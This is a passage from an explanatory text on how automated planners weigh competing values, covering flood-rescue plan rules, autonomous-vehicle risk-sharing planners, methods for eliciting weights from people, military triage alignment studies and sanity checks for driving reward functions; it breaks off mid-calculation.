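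A hard limit is a condition that a plan must meet, however well it scores otherwise. Setting one means assuming that breaking it is never worthwhile, and plans score no higher for staying well within it. Hard limits also require a rule for choosing among the plans that pass, and a fallback in case none do.

A very large weight can be outweighed, unlike a hard limit, but software documents don't always distinguish the two clearly. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a planner that normally gives areas closed by traffic rules a large penalty, much as it does obstacles. When the planner has to look for a better path, it can temporarily lower that penalty and route the vehicle through a closed area. This may be sensible behind a broken-down lorry, but an approver who took the rule for a prohibition would be wrong.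 In *The Ethical Decision Head*, the "hard" safety constraints are part of R_base, so a high enough score for learned preferences can outweigh them.

A worst-off rule, or maximin, picks the plan whose worst-off person fares best. It assumes that benefits to others never make up for a loss to the worst-off, however many people benefit. It also requires one scale of harm for everybody, so the flood team would have to decide whether an injured rescuer is worse off than a resident who spends half the night on a roof. If the team applies the rule only to how long residents wait, plan B wins, because it leaves nobody waiting over three hours. If the team applies it to the worst injury that could happen, however unlikely, the three plans tie, since a rescuer could get hurt under any of them.

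### Attitude to risk

The flood formula treats a 1% chance of an injury as a hundredth of an injury. Suppose one plan puts four rescuers in the same boat, with a 1% chance of an accident that injures them all. Another plan gives them a boat each, and each boat has a separate 1% chance of an accident that injures its rescuer. Both plans have 0.04 expected injuries and lose 2 points, but many rescue services would worry more about an accident injuring a whole crew at once.

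A service can express that worry by making the penalty rise faster than the number of injuries, for example by squaring the number. The penalty for four injuries at once is then 50 × 16 = 800 points, so a 1% chance of that carries an expected penalty of 8 points. The expected penalty for the four separate boats is only about 2.1 points.

The software has to apply the penalty to each simulated run before averaging the results. If it averages the injuries first, it gets 0.04 for both boat plans above and the difference between them disappears, even though the documented formula contains a square. A builder can use these two plans to check the order.

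### Why no weights select plan C

Let a be the points for each person reached and b the points lost for each expected injury, while w is still the penalty for each long wait. The scores are:

- Plan A: 6a − 0.01b − 2w
- Plan B: 4a − 0.03b
- Plan C: 4.4a − 0.02b − w

With a at 1 and b at 50, as before, the winner depends on w:

| w | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3.5** | 2.5 | 2.4 |
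| 1.5 | **2.5** | **2.5** | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | **2.5** | 1.4 |

Plans A and B tie at the tipping point of 1.5, but plan C never wins, whatever positive values a, b and w take. The average of the scores for plans A and B is 5a − 0.02b − w. Plan C matches that average on injuries and waiting but reaches 4.4 people instead of 5, so its score is always 0.6a lower. The better of plans A and B scores at least their average, so it always beats plan C.

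A strict priority order can't select plan C either, because plan C comes second in every column. Yet a leader could easily prefer it. Suppose the leader requires that at most one person wait over three hours and that the chance of an injury be below 2.5%. Plan A leaves two people waiting that long and plan B has a 3% chance of an injury, so only plan C is acceptable. The leader can't express these limits using weights alone.

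A curved penalty can also put plan C first. If the formula squares the number of people waiting and w is 0.8, plan A scores 2.3, plan B 2.5 and plan C 2.6, assuming that each plan leaves the same number waiting in every simulated run. The first person left waiting on a roof lowers the score by 0.8 points, and the second lowers it by a further 2.4, three times as much.

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
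| Weighted sum, w below 1.5 | A |
| Weighted sum, w above 1.5 | B |
| Priority order with injuries or people reached first | A |
| Priority order with long waits first | B |
| Shortest wait for the worst-off resident | B |
| Limits of one person waiting and under 2.5% risk | C |
| Squared penalty for waiting, w at 0.8 | C |

Every row uses the same predictions, so the form of the rule is a value judgement, and it comes before the choice of weights. A rescue service that gives its leaders a weighted sum and a slider for w has already ruled out plan C, and the leaders will not discover this by moving the slider.

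Limits need the same scrutiny. If the service relaxes the limit on injuries from 2.5% to 3.5%, plan B also passes, and the service needs a rule for choosing between plans B and C. The original formula ranks plan B higher, by 2.5 to 2.4, while a rule that favours the plan reaching the most people puts plan C first.

### An ethical planner for automated cars

*An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) combines elements of all four rules in one planner that aims to share risk fairly among road users. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each would create for each road user. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity and, from the highest level that contains any, chooses the path with the lowest cost-function value.

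The risk to a road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

R = p × H

A neural network that predicts where other road users will go supplies p. The harm H runs from 0 to 1, and Geisslinger and colleagues fitted it to US crash records, with one version for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. It depends on the area of impact and on the effective collision speed. For road user A in a collision with B, this speed is

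Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the effective speed is 9.4 m/s for the cyclist and 0.6 m/s for the car. The researchers deliberately left out age and gender. This avoids ranking people by personal characteristics, but it also means that the planner expects a collision to hurt a frail 80-year-old no more than a healthy adult.

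The planner combines the risks in a weighted sum:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk across road users.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it penalises inequality.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, regardless of probability, raised to a power of at least 1. This is the worst-off rule, in the form of a cost that other costs can outweigh.
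- J_R adds up the risks of the people responsible for the danger, each multiplied by a share of responsibility between 0 and just under 1. Subtracting it gives less weight to the safety of someone who breaks the traffic rules. Drivers of motor vehicles also carry a small share because of the danger that their vehicles' mass brings to the road.

In normal driving, the planner adds penalties for discomfort and travel time to J_risk. It also has a maximum acceptable risk, which a path may exceed only if there is no other option. For example, a car will stay behind a group of cyclists if overtaking them would exceed the maximum. When no fully valid path exists, the planner minimises J_risk alone, which gives safety strict priority over comfort and travel time.

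Geisslinger and colleagues compared this planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with a selfish version, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard version, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, the ethical planner kept the car's risk close to the selfish planner's and lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The simulated accidents gave less clear support because harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, though there were few accidents to compare. The researchers left J_R out of the tests because the other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car.

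They gave the principles equal weights for the tests and left the final weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a future social consensus. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, later derived weights from a survey. In the published code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, users can switch between the ethical, selfish and standard weights by changing one word in a command. Rerunning all the scenarios takes about 48 hours on suitable hardware, so an approver could realistically ask for results under several sets of weights.

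### Conflicts inside the formula

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, objected that the principles can conflict and that how the planner resolves this isn't transparent. A small calculation supports their objection. Suppose there are two road users and two possible paths. On path X, each has a risk of 0.04. On path Y, one has no risk and the other has a risk of 0.03, so both are safer than on path X.

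| Path | Average risk (J_B) | Difference (J_E) | Sum at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.04 | 0 | **0.04** |
| Y | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.045 |

Equal weights are not neutral here, because if the other costs are the same, they make the planner take path X, which puts both people in more danger for the sake of equality. With any number of road users, J_B and J_E together can't favour a path that is more dangerous for everyone if the weight on equality is at most half the weight on average risk.

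The responsibility term, J_R, has a similar problem. Geisslinger and colleagues gave it the weight w_B so that increasing the risk to a person at fault would never lower the total cost. But the formula in their 2022 preprint divides J_B by the number of road users and doesn't divide J_R. With five road users and a responsibility share of 0.5, each unit of risk to the person at fault adds 0.2 to J_B and 0.5 to J_R, so a higher risk lowers the total cost. Dividing both terms by the number of road users would fix this. The simulations couldn't have revealed the error, because they omitted J_R.

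The researchers divided by the number of road users to keep the risk cost on the same scale in busy and quiet streets, but this also makes a risk to one person count for less when more people who are safe are present. If one cyclist has a risk of 0.1 and everyone else has none, J_B is 0.05 in a scene with two road users and 0.005 in a scene with twenty. The cost of a minute's delay is the same in both scenes, so the planner will accept more danger to the cyclist to save time when there are eighteen more safe bystanders.

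### Later planners

Li and Okhrin reused the average, equality and worst-off costs to train driving software, and compared two ways of applying them. One subtracts the costs from the reward, as in a weighted sum. The other sets a limit on the costs and maximises the reward within that limit. They tested the trained software in 75 scenarios from real traffic that hadn't been used in training.

| Use of the ethical costs in training | Average risk to other road users |
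|---|---|
| None | 0.398 |
| Subtracted from the reward | 0.158 |
| Limit of 1.0, 0.75 or 0.6 | 0.134, 0.139 or 0.165 |
| The same limits, with extra practice on rare dangerous moments | 0.099, 0.088 or 0.071 |

Replacing the penalty with a limit made little difference alone. Results improved clearly only when the software also practised more on rare dangerous moments, and a stricter limit lowered the risk only with this extra practice. Results varied widely between scenarios. The best average was 0.071, with a standard deviation of 0.074.

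This limit is also weaker than the flood leader's, because it applies to the expected total cost over many drives, and a single drive can exceed it. During training, the software maximises

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

and raises λ for as long as the average cost is above the limit. The multiplier λ works as a weight on ethical cost. Choosing a limit of 0.6 therefore also sets an exchange rate between risk and progress, although no person picks the number.

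Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that a planner should account for risk from each road user's point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may have plenty of room, but the other driver doesn't know it is there. Their planner averages the car's own risk with the risk as others would estimate it. In 683 simulated scenarios, this raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with a planner that accounted only for the car. A fully altruistic planner did worst overall, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer.

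They criticise the 2023 planner for treating risk as the same from every side. That criticism is fair about blind spots, but the planner's harm formula does give different figures for a car and a cyclist. Their own results depend on uncertainty levels that they assigned by hand to the other road users.

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, scored four ways for a car to deal with a slow cyclist on a road where solid lines forbid overtaking: staying behind, or passing with a small, medium or large gap. The score combined a policymaker's concern for lane rules, the driver's for time, and the cyclist's for safety and comfort. With equal weights, passing with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights changed which option scored highest.

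The scales also contain a trade-off, which a reader of the three weights wouldn't notice. Each metre that the car is too close lowers the cyclist's score by the same proportion as each second that it follows for too long. Suryana and colleagues also multiply the score by a balance factor, meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. But for a given set of weights, the factor is the same for all four options, so it can't change their order. If one person's weight is zero, all four options score zero.

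### Goods that resist a common scale

All these formulas put different goods on one scale, and some philosophers deny that this is always possible. They call two goods incommensurable if they have no common measure. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) gives the example of software that prescribes cancer treatment and would have to weigh a human life against the cost of a drug.

A standard argument for incommensurability uses a small improvement. Suppose the last boat can save either a town's historical archive or a family's horses, and the leader thinks neither choice is better. If the two were equally good, adding one box of documents to the archive should make the leader prefer it. But the leader may still have no preference, which suggests the two were not equal. A value function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

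The usual reply is that the boat has to go somewhere, and any choice implies an exchange rate, as the drone camera's threshold did for people on roofs. Bontempi shows how to estimate one from outside, without seeing the software's formula. Take a car that must decide whether an unclear object is a person and brake if so. Bontempi's formula is

(loss from a needless stop) / (loss from a missed person) = s × (people / other objects)

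where s is the extra share of people that the car would detect for each extra share of other objects that it braked for. Suppose a car meets a million unclear objects, of which 1,000 are people, and s is 0.2. Making the brakes more sensitive could then catch 0.2% more of the people, or two, in return for needless stops at 1% more of the other objects, or 9,990. A company that leaves the setting where it is acts as if missing one person were about as bad as 4,995 needless stops. Bontempi recovered such ratios for 20 simulated decision-makers, using a record of their choices and the correct answers.

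This is useful to an inspector, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A leader who tosses a coin to decide between the archive and the horses also makes a choice, but it would be odd to infer from the result how much the leader values horses. The method assumes that the decision-maker has minimised a weighted sum of losses, which a badly tuned car hasn't done. Bontempi also argues that a driver in Naples who accepts the style of a car trained in the Arizona desert implicitly puts a lower weight on human life than the car's designers did. But the driver may not know how the car was trained.

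Plan C is also a problem for the reply. A leader can choose it, but no fixed exchange rates between people reached, injuries and long waits could have produced that choice. Even choosing plan A over plan B, with the other weights unchanged, shows only that w is below 1.5. Choices limit which trade-offs a person can consistently hold, but they don't always reveal an exchange rate.

A planner doesn't have to rank every pair of plans. Bontempi lists outranking methods, which compare options two at a time on several criteria, and some of these allow the result that neither option is better. The flood software could then show both plans to the leader, or use an approved fallback if there is no time to ask. A service that refuses to give a rescuer's injury a weight can instead set a limit on the risk of injury. It is still trading the crew's safety against the rescue of people on the roofs, because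 a limit of zero would keep every boat ashore and a limit of 2.5% accepts some danger to the crew.

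## Obtaining priorities from people

Every rule for ranking plans needs numerical weights and limits, which the people entitled to set them have to supply. If nobody does, the software still acts on some priority. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) gives an example from triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, recognised 42% of emergencies and referred 8% of the other cases, which implies a strong preference for saving resources over catching emergencies. The paper attributes much of one deployed triage tool's unsafe default behaviour to the lack of any stated priority between avoiding missed emergencies and avoiding false alarms. When the researchers stated a priority in plain language, capable models shifted towards it.

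Getting a priority from a person can be harder than giving it to a machine. Few rescue leaders have a figure in mind for how bad a three-hour wait is compared with a broken wrist, and the figure they give depends on how the interviewer asks.

### Rating and swing weighting

The quickest method is direct rating, in which the leader divides 100 points among the outcomes by importance. Suppose the flood team's leader gives 60 points to avoiding injuries, 20 to reaching people within the hour and 20 to avoiding long waits. One engineer reads these as the values of single units, so an injury to a rescuer is 3 times as bad as failing to reach one person in time. Another reads them as the values of the differences between the three plans. Cutting the chance of an injury from 3% to 1% is then worth 60 points, or 3,000 per expected injury. Reaching six people instead of four is worth 20 points, or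 10 per person, so an injury is 300 times as bad. Both readings fit the leader's answer, but their results differ by a factor of 100.

The weights people state depend on how the question is asked, for several reasons. A question about importance doesn't specify how much of each outcome is at stake, so people imagine an amount. They also tend to spread their points across whatever lines are on the form, so injuries usually get more points in total when boat crews and medics have separate lines than when a single line covers both. And many people have no settled view of how bad an injury is compared with a night on a roof, so they form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

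An interviewer can check for the first problem by asking again about the faster river, where the chance of an injury varies from 1% to 21%. That range is ten times as wide as before, so on the second engineer's reading, avoiding injuries should get about 94 of the 100 points. If the leader still gives it 60, the leader is responding more to the word "injury" than to the amount of danger.

Swing weighting avoids this by putting the amounts into the question:

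1. The interviewer writes down the worst and best level of each outcome. For the flood plans, these are four or six people reached, a 3% or 1% chance of an injury, and two or no people left waiting.
2. The leader imagines a plan with the worst level of everything, and picks the outcome to move from worst to best first. That swing scores 100.
3. The leader scores the other swings in comparison.
4. The interviewer divides each score by the size of its swing, which gives a weight per unit.
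5. The interviewer shows the leader the exchange rates and the ranking that follow from the weights, and asks whether they look right.

Suppose the leader would first end the long waits (100 points), then reach two more people (80), then cut the risk (40). This works out to 50 points for each person left waiting, 40 for each person reached and 2,000 for each expected injury. Dividing by 40 gives weights of 1.25, 1 and 50. The leader ranked the cut in risk last, but the weight on injuries is still 50, as in the original formula, because the swing in risk was small. With these weights, plan A scores 3 and plan B scores 2.5.

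If the leader had scored the second swing at 60 instead of 80, plans A and B would tie. Few people can reliably tell a 60 from an 80, so the interviewer should record a range for each score and check whether the ranking holds across those ranges. The method has failed if the leader rejects the exchange rates in step 5, for instance by refusing two more percentage points of risk to reach one more person, or if the leader looks at the three plans and wants plan C. No weights can put plan C first, so in that case the interviewer has to change the form of the rule.

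### Choices between plans

Some leaders find it easier to choose than to score, so the interviewer shows them two plans at a time. Each choice narrows the range of possible weights. With the other weights at 1 and 50, a leader who prefers plan A to plan B has a w below 1.5. The next two plans might have equal risk, but one reaches five people and leaves one waiting, while the other reaches four and leaves nobody waiting. A leader who prefers the second has a w above 1. After these two choices, w lies between 1 and 1.5. The interviewer can stop once every value left in the range gives the same best plan for each of the service's past floods.

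The list should include one pair twice, in opposite orders, and one pair in which the first plan is better in every column. A leader who changes their answer or picks the worse plan is probably tired or guessing. A leader who always picks the plan with the fewest people waiting may be using a shortcut to get through the list or may really hold a strict priority order, so the interviewer has to ask which.

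Psychologists have found that people may choose one of two options and still give the other a higher score. An interviewer who asks for both choices and scores can at least find these pairs and raise them with the leader.

### Priorities inferred from past behaviour

A rescue service could also infer priorities from its logs instead of interviewing people. In this method, called inverse reinforcement learning, software looks for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would have been the best available.

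Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who always picks option a over options b and c. Any reward function that ranks a highest fits these choices, whichever way it ranks b and c. Similarly, if the flood team's log shows only plan A, we can't tell from it whether the leader cares a good deal about waiting or not at all.

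Logged choices also reflect more than preferences. The leader may have chosen plan A because one boat was out of fuel, or by mistake. If the planner recommended plan A and the leader accepted it, the log mostly reflects the planner's old weights, and software that learned from it would confirm them. An approver should ask how much the weights could vary and still fit the logs equally well. It is a bad sign if the range is wide, if the fitted weights poorly predict choices on other nights, or if the leaders concerned don't recognise the priorities as their own.

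### What a value means and how much it matters

Two people who seem to disagree about priorities may only disagree about what a word means. One might call a team fair if it shares the workload equally, the other if everybody gives as much as they take. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore separate the *grounding* of a value from a person's *value system*. The grounding is the value's meaning in a particular domain, expressed as a number for how well each course of action serves it. The value system is the weight the person gives to each grounded value.

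In one example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly longer motorway. On efficiency, measured by time lost, the city route scores −1.8 and the motorway −2.1. On sustainability, measured by fuel, the city route scores −2.0 and the motorway −1.2. If the driver counts efficiency twice as much as sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway even though it scores worse on efficiency.

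The method first learns the grounding, which is a reward function for each value. Experts compare pairs of action sequences and indicate how much better one is than the other on that value, and a neural network learns a reward function that reproduces their comparisons. The size of each difference matters because the software later adds the values together, and knowing only which sequence is fairer wouldn't show how much fairness to trade for speed. The software then keeps the grounding fixed and adjusts a person's weights on the values until a planner that uses them behaves as the person does.

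Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated people in two settings. In the first, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism (following good practice, such as getting the right equipment before containing a fire) against proximity (getting people out no matter what). The learned groundings ranked about 99% of test pairs correctly, and the software recovered each firefighter's weights to within 0.002.

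The second setting was a map of Shanghai with 714 road segments, on which drivers weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The software learned to choose exactly the same routes as every simulated driver, apart from ties, but it often got the weights wrong:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
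| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The first driver gave sustainability no weight, but the software inferred a weight of about 15%. Driving on faster roads on this map also uses less fuel, so a driver in a hurry makes much the same choices as one who wants to save petrol. The error hardly matters in Shanghai, but it could in a city where taking the fastest road uses the most fuel. A flood service has a similar problem, because plans that reach more people early usually leave fewer waiting. It may never be possible to infer from its logs how much its leaders care about each goal.

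The test conditions favoured the method because the simulated people followed a weighted sum without mistakes and the software received their complete decision rules instead of a sample of their trips. The method also assumes that everyone shares one grounding, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept may not hold in a multicultural society. They have not yet tested it on real people making a series of decisions. The split is still useful without the software, because an interviewer can ask which plan is fairest before asking how much fairness should count.

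### A workshop with eight soldiers

All these methods need an initial list of outcomes. A workshop can produce one, and participants often raise things that the designers hadn't considered. In a study for the Dutch Ministry of Defence, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues invited eight soldiers to try out a hypothetical future team of three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots (*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, 2023). The robots had the abilities that the researchers expected in about eight years.

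The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town in an invented country, where an explosion had damaged a block of flats. Nobody knew whether it was an accident or an attack. One team had to find and rescue victims, while another secretly gathered intelligence on possible attackers. A week later the soldiers came back for a workshop, went through the scenario step by step, and named the values at stake. The researchers arranged these in a map with three layers:

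- the mission, with values such as justice, peace, and the safety and health of citizens and troops
- the robot, with effectiveness, accuracy, reliability and transparency
- the way people and robots work together, with trust, training, responsibility and accountability

The soldiers also discussed conflicts between the values. One said that troops who wanted to avoid all risk to themselves could have stayed at home. Another would always put care before speed. Taken literally, that is a strict priority order, so an interviewer should ask how much longer a search could take before the soldier would accept less care.

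The exercise gave the researchers new requirements for the next version of the design. Soldiers valued control but didn't want to approve every small action, so the design has to limit communication, for example by letting people make more of the moral decisions before the mission. Soldiers felt less in control when a robot was out of sight, so the design has to keep them aware of where it is and what it is doing. The robot must stay near people, because it can't arrest anyone and an enemy who spots it will expect more troops. It should not go on missions that require silence. It also needs to follow instructions prepared in case the plan changes. The soldiers also found that the robot could miss victims whom a standing person would see, because its cameras are 70 cm off the ground.

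The study produced no weights, and van Diggelen and colleagues don't report a test of the revised design. All eight participants were soldiers, although the researchers recommend including ethicists and representatives of civilians in such work. Civilians might have disagreed about searching homes, for instance. A workshop has probably failed if it produces a list of values that nobody would oppose but doesn't decide what happens when two of them conflict. It has probably also failed if everyone agrees with the most senior person in the room.

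### In the Moment

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tried to copy individual people's priorities into software. Its *In the Moment* research programme investigates whether people are more willing to delegate high-stakes decisions to software that is aligned with them personally. The programme began with battlefield triage, where experts often disagree. Under the original plan (DARPA, 2022), triage professionals would judge decisions without knowing whether they came from a human, software with information about key human attributes, or baseline software without that information.

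The attributes have changed several times. An early list, which *ALIGN* (2025) defines, included fairness, moral desert, protocol focus (following rules even when that seems wasteful) and continuing care (staying with current patients). A more recent list comes from McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*:

| Attribute | What a medic with a high score tends to do |
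|---|---|
| Merit focus | Give priority according to patients' moral responsibility for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | Give priority to patients from their own unit |
| Personal safety | Protect themselves first when there is danger |
| Search or stay | Look for more casualties instead of treating the current ones |

**Measuring the medic.** Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe how one team measured such attributes. Participants read about events facing a combat medic and answered a series of "probes", each a hard choice designed to bring out one attribute. To measure how much someone cares about the number of lives saved, a probe might set several moderately injured patients against one who is badly hurt. People don't answer every probe in the same way, so the researchers recorded the spread of each person's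 answers instead of an average. They then compared it with the software's spread, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

P is the medic's distribution, Q is the software's, M is the average of the two, and KL measures how badly one distribution approximates another. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a medic picks the casualty with the better chance of survival in 80% of cases and the software does so in 50%, the divergence is about 0.07. The divergence compares only how often each choice is made, so two deciders who each pick that casualty half the time have a divergence of 0 even if they disagree in every case.

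The simplest way to match a language model to a medic is to describe the attribute in the model's instructions. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) did this for high and low levels of each attribute. For example, a model with low protocol focus was allowed to break a rule that would lead to a worse outcome. Another system looked up earlier triage decisions labelled for the attribute and adapted them to the new case.

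Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a third method. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple formula picks the option whose ratings are closest to the medic's own scores. Suppose a medic scores 0.2 for merit focus and 0.9 for affiliation focus. An option with ratings of 0.4 and 0.8 is at a distance of 0.22, and one with ratings of 0.2 and 0.1 is at a distance of 0.8, so the software picks the first. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the technical paper behind the method, notes that the same ratings work for any target, so a new medic only needs a new set of scores. The formula ranks options by how close they are to the amount of each attribute the medic would choose, whereas a value function ranks an option higher the more it has of a good attribute. Software matched to a moderately fair medic can therefore reject an option for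 being too fair.

In a study of 32 participants, including military medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust. They had used about 12 probes per attribute, although their analysis suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50. In a follow-up, they gave participants scores for how severe each injury was, to make the trade-offs clearer. Alignment on the number of lives saved then predicted trust and delegation, but alignment on patients' later quality of life did not. When the researchers rescored the same data with a new method, which estimated each person's profile from patterns in a larger group's answers, alignment on either attribute predicted trust and delegation. Since they developed that method after seeing the first scores fail, this result needs confirmation in new participants.

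McVay and colleagues report the latest figures, from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. When forced to choose between matched and baseline software, participants chose the matched version 85% of the time. Kitware gives 85% as the goal for the programme's second phase, up from 60%. The odds of choosing the matched version rose by a factor of 2.75 for each unit of alignment. Alignment was more weakly linked to trust, with a correlation of 0.23, which means it accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The attribute scores also predicted what people did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, such as the order they treated patients in, so the probes seem to measure more than how people answer questionnaires.

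Medical staff therefore appear to prefer software that decides as they would. But the 85% comes from a forced choice between two machines, and medics who prefer one of them might still rather make the decision themselves. The UK ran similar trials in October 2025 with military medics, who learned only afterwards that they had been judging an AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes these trials but gives no results.

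*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler experiment that helps explain the preference. In it, 263 people without medical training made triage choices, then saw a decider make the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the decider agreed with them. Because these people had no expertise for the software to match, the result suggests that people trust agreement itself, whether or not the shared judgement is good.

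### When experts disagree

In the Moment deals with disagreement by giving each expert a matched machine. A rescue service that wants one rule for all its teams has to find out what the experts disagree about. They may expect different things to happen, so the interviewer should first give everyone the same predictions. They may also mean different things by a value such as fairness, which will become clear if they rank the plans differently on fairness alone. Any disagreement that remains is about how much weight each value should get. Questioning each expert twice, some weeks apart, also helps. If one expert's two sets of answers differ as much as the answers of two different experts, there may be no real disagreement to settle.

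The next step is to check whether the disagreement changes any decisions. Experts who set w at 1.1 and 1.4 would both send the boats out on plan A. If the experts' weights select different plans, averaging them may not help. Suppose two experts set w at 1 and a third sets it at 4. The average is 2, which selects plan B, although two of the three prefer plan A. The service can instead run the planner with each expert's weight and refer any case where the plans differ to whoever has the authority to decide.

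### Whether the machine should resemble its operator

There are good reasons to match a machine's priorities to those of the person who answers for it. Operators can predict what it will do, and they are less likely to have to defend a choice they would never have made. If there is no right answer, it is also hard to argue that another expert's priorities would be better.

The weakness of this argument is that matching copies all of the operator's tendencies, including those the operator shouldn't act on. *ALIGN* gives favouring your own group as an example of unfairness, but McVay and colleagues list favouring your own unit as "affiliation focus", a trait that software can reproduce on request. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine which wounded soldiers are treated first. A machine that closely matches a medic who favours their own unit could therefore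 break that rule more consistently than the medic, who can reconsider.

Matching also leaves out the patients. Two soldiers with the same wound may get different treatment because different medics' profiles were loaded that day, just as treatment can depend on which leader is on duty. *From Talk to Triage* argues that allowing for different people's values is necessary for alignment but not sufficient, and that researchers must also ask whose values, and which ones, a machine should follow. People's willingness to delegate to a machine doesn't show that it follows the right values. The In the Moment studies measured trust and delegation, not how many patients would have lived. A machine with slightly different priorities and much better predictions might save more patients.

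A more defensible target is similarity within limits. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* raises the question of how far an AI agent should adopt its user's attitude to risk, and what limits society and the designers should place on it. For triage, a medical service could set affiliation focus to zero for everyone and let each medic's profile determine whether to search or stay when both choices are reasonable. It could also show medics their scores before loading them into any system, because a medic who learns that the probes found a strong preference for their own unit may want software that corrects it.

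## Testing the priorities before use

Even if a rescue service has collected its priorities carefully, the person who approves the planner still has to check whether the software ranks plans by them. The designers' explanations are of limited help, because the engineer who chose a weight may have left the company, and the weight may not have the effect the engineer intended. The following procedure requires only the scoring rule or, failing that, a way to submit plans and see how the software ranks them.

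1. Get the complete rule: every item it scores, the weights, the discount on later rewards, and the conditions that end a run.
2. Write down pairs of outcomes that almost everyone would rank the same way, and score both. Include doing nothing as one of the outcomes.
3. Calculate the level of risk at which the rule ranks acting and doing nothing as equal, and compare it with a figure from outside the project.
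4. Look for harms that change no item in the score, and for harms that change two.
5. Run the planner and study any plan that scores well but looks odd.
6. Repeat the tests on cases that the designers did not use for tuning, and on both sides of every cut-off in the software.

### Crashing or staying parked

Several of these steps come from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), which presents eight "sanity checks" for reward functions. Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications about driving software that learns from rewards, and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount, time step and end conditions, so they wrote to the researchers for the rest. The publications date from 2017 to 2020 and mostly concern simulators, so the results describe past research and don't assess the cars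 now on the road. The checks, however, apply to any planner with a value function.

The simplest test compares the score for a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination with the score for a car that never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues could calculate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher.

A rule that gives points for progress can score a crash higher than staying parked. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every 100 metres and loses 20 points for a crash. If it crashes halfway through a 10 km trip, it has earned 50 points and ends with 30, while a parked car has none. Each number looks reasonable alone, and the designer may never have added them up for a drive that ends in a crash.

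Other pairs test the form of the scoring rule. In one, the first car always drops its passengers halfway to their destination, while the second completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. If the rule gives credit in proportion to the distance covered, both cars get the same average score. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels, since a passenger left halfway may be worse off than one who stayed at home.

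### How much risk a rule accepts

Two of the nine reward functions ranked staying parked above crashing, but their crash penalties may still have been too small. A car that drives will sometimes crash, and the penalty determines how often it can crash before the reward function ranks staying parked above driving. That crash rate is an indifference point, like the probability at which the flood team's software should send a boat to a warm shape on a roof.

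Let G be the total score of an outcome. Doing nothing leads to outcome B for certain. Acting leads to the good outcome C with probability p and to the bad outcome A otherwise. The rule ranks acting and doing nothing as equal when

G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

Suppose a parked car scores 0, a completed 10 km trip scores +1, and a drive that ends in a crash halfway scores −100 in total, including any points for progress. Then

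0 = p − 100 × (1 − p)

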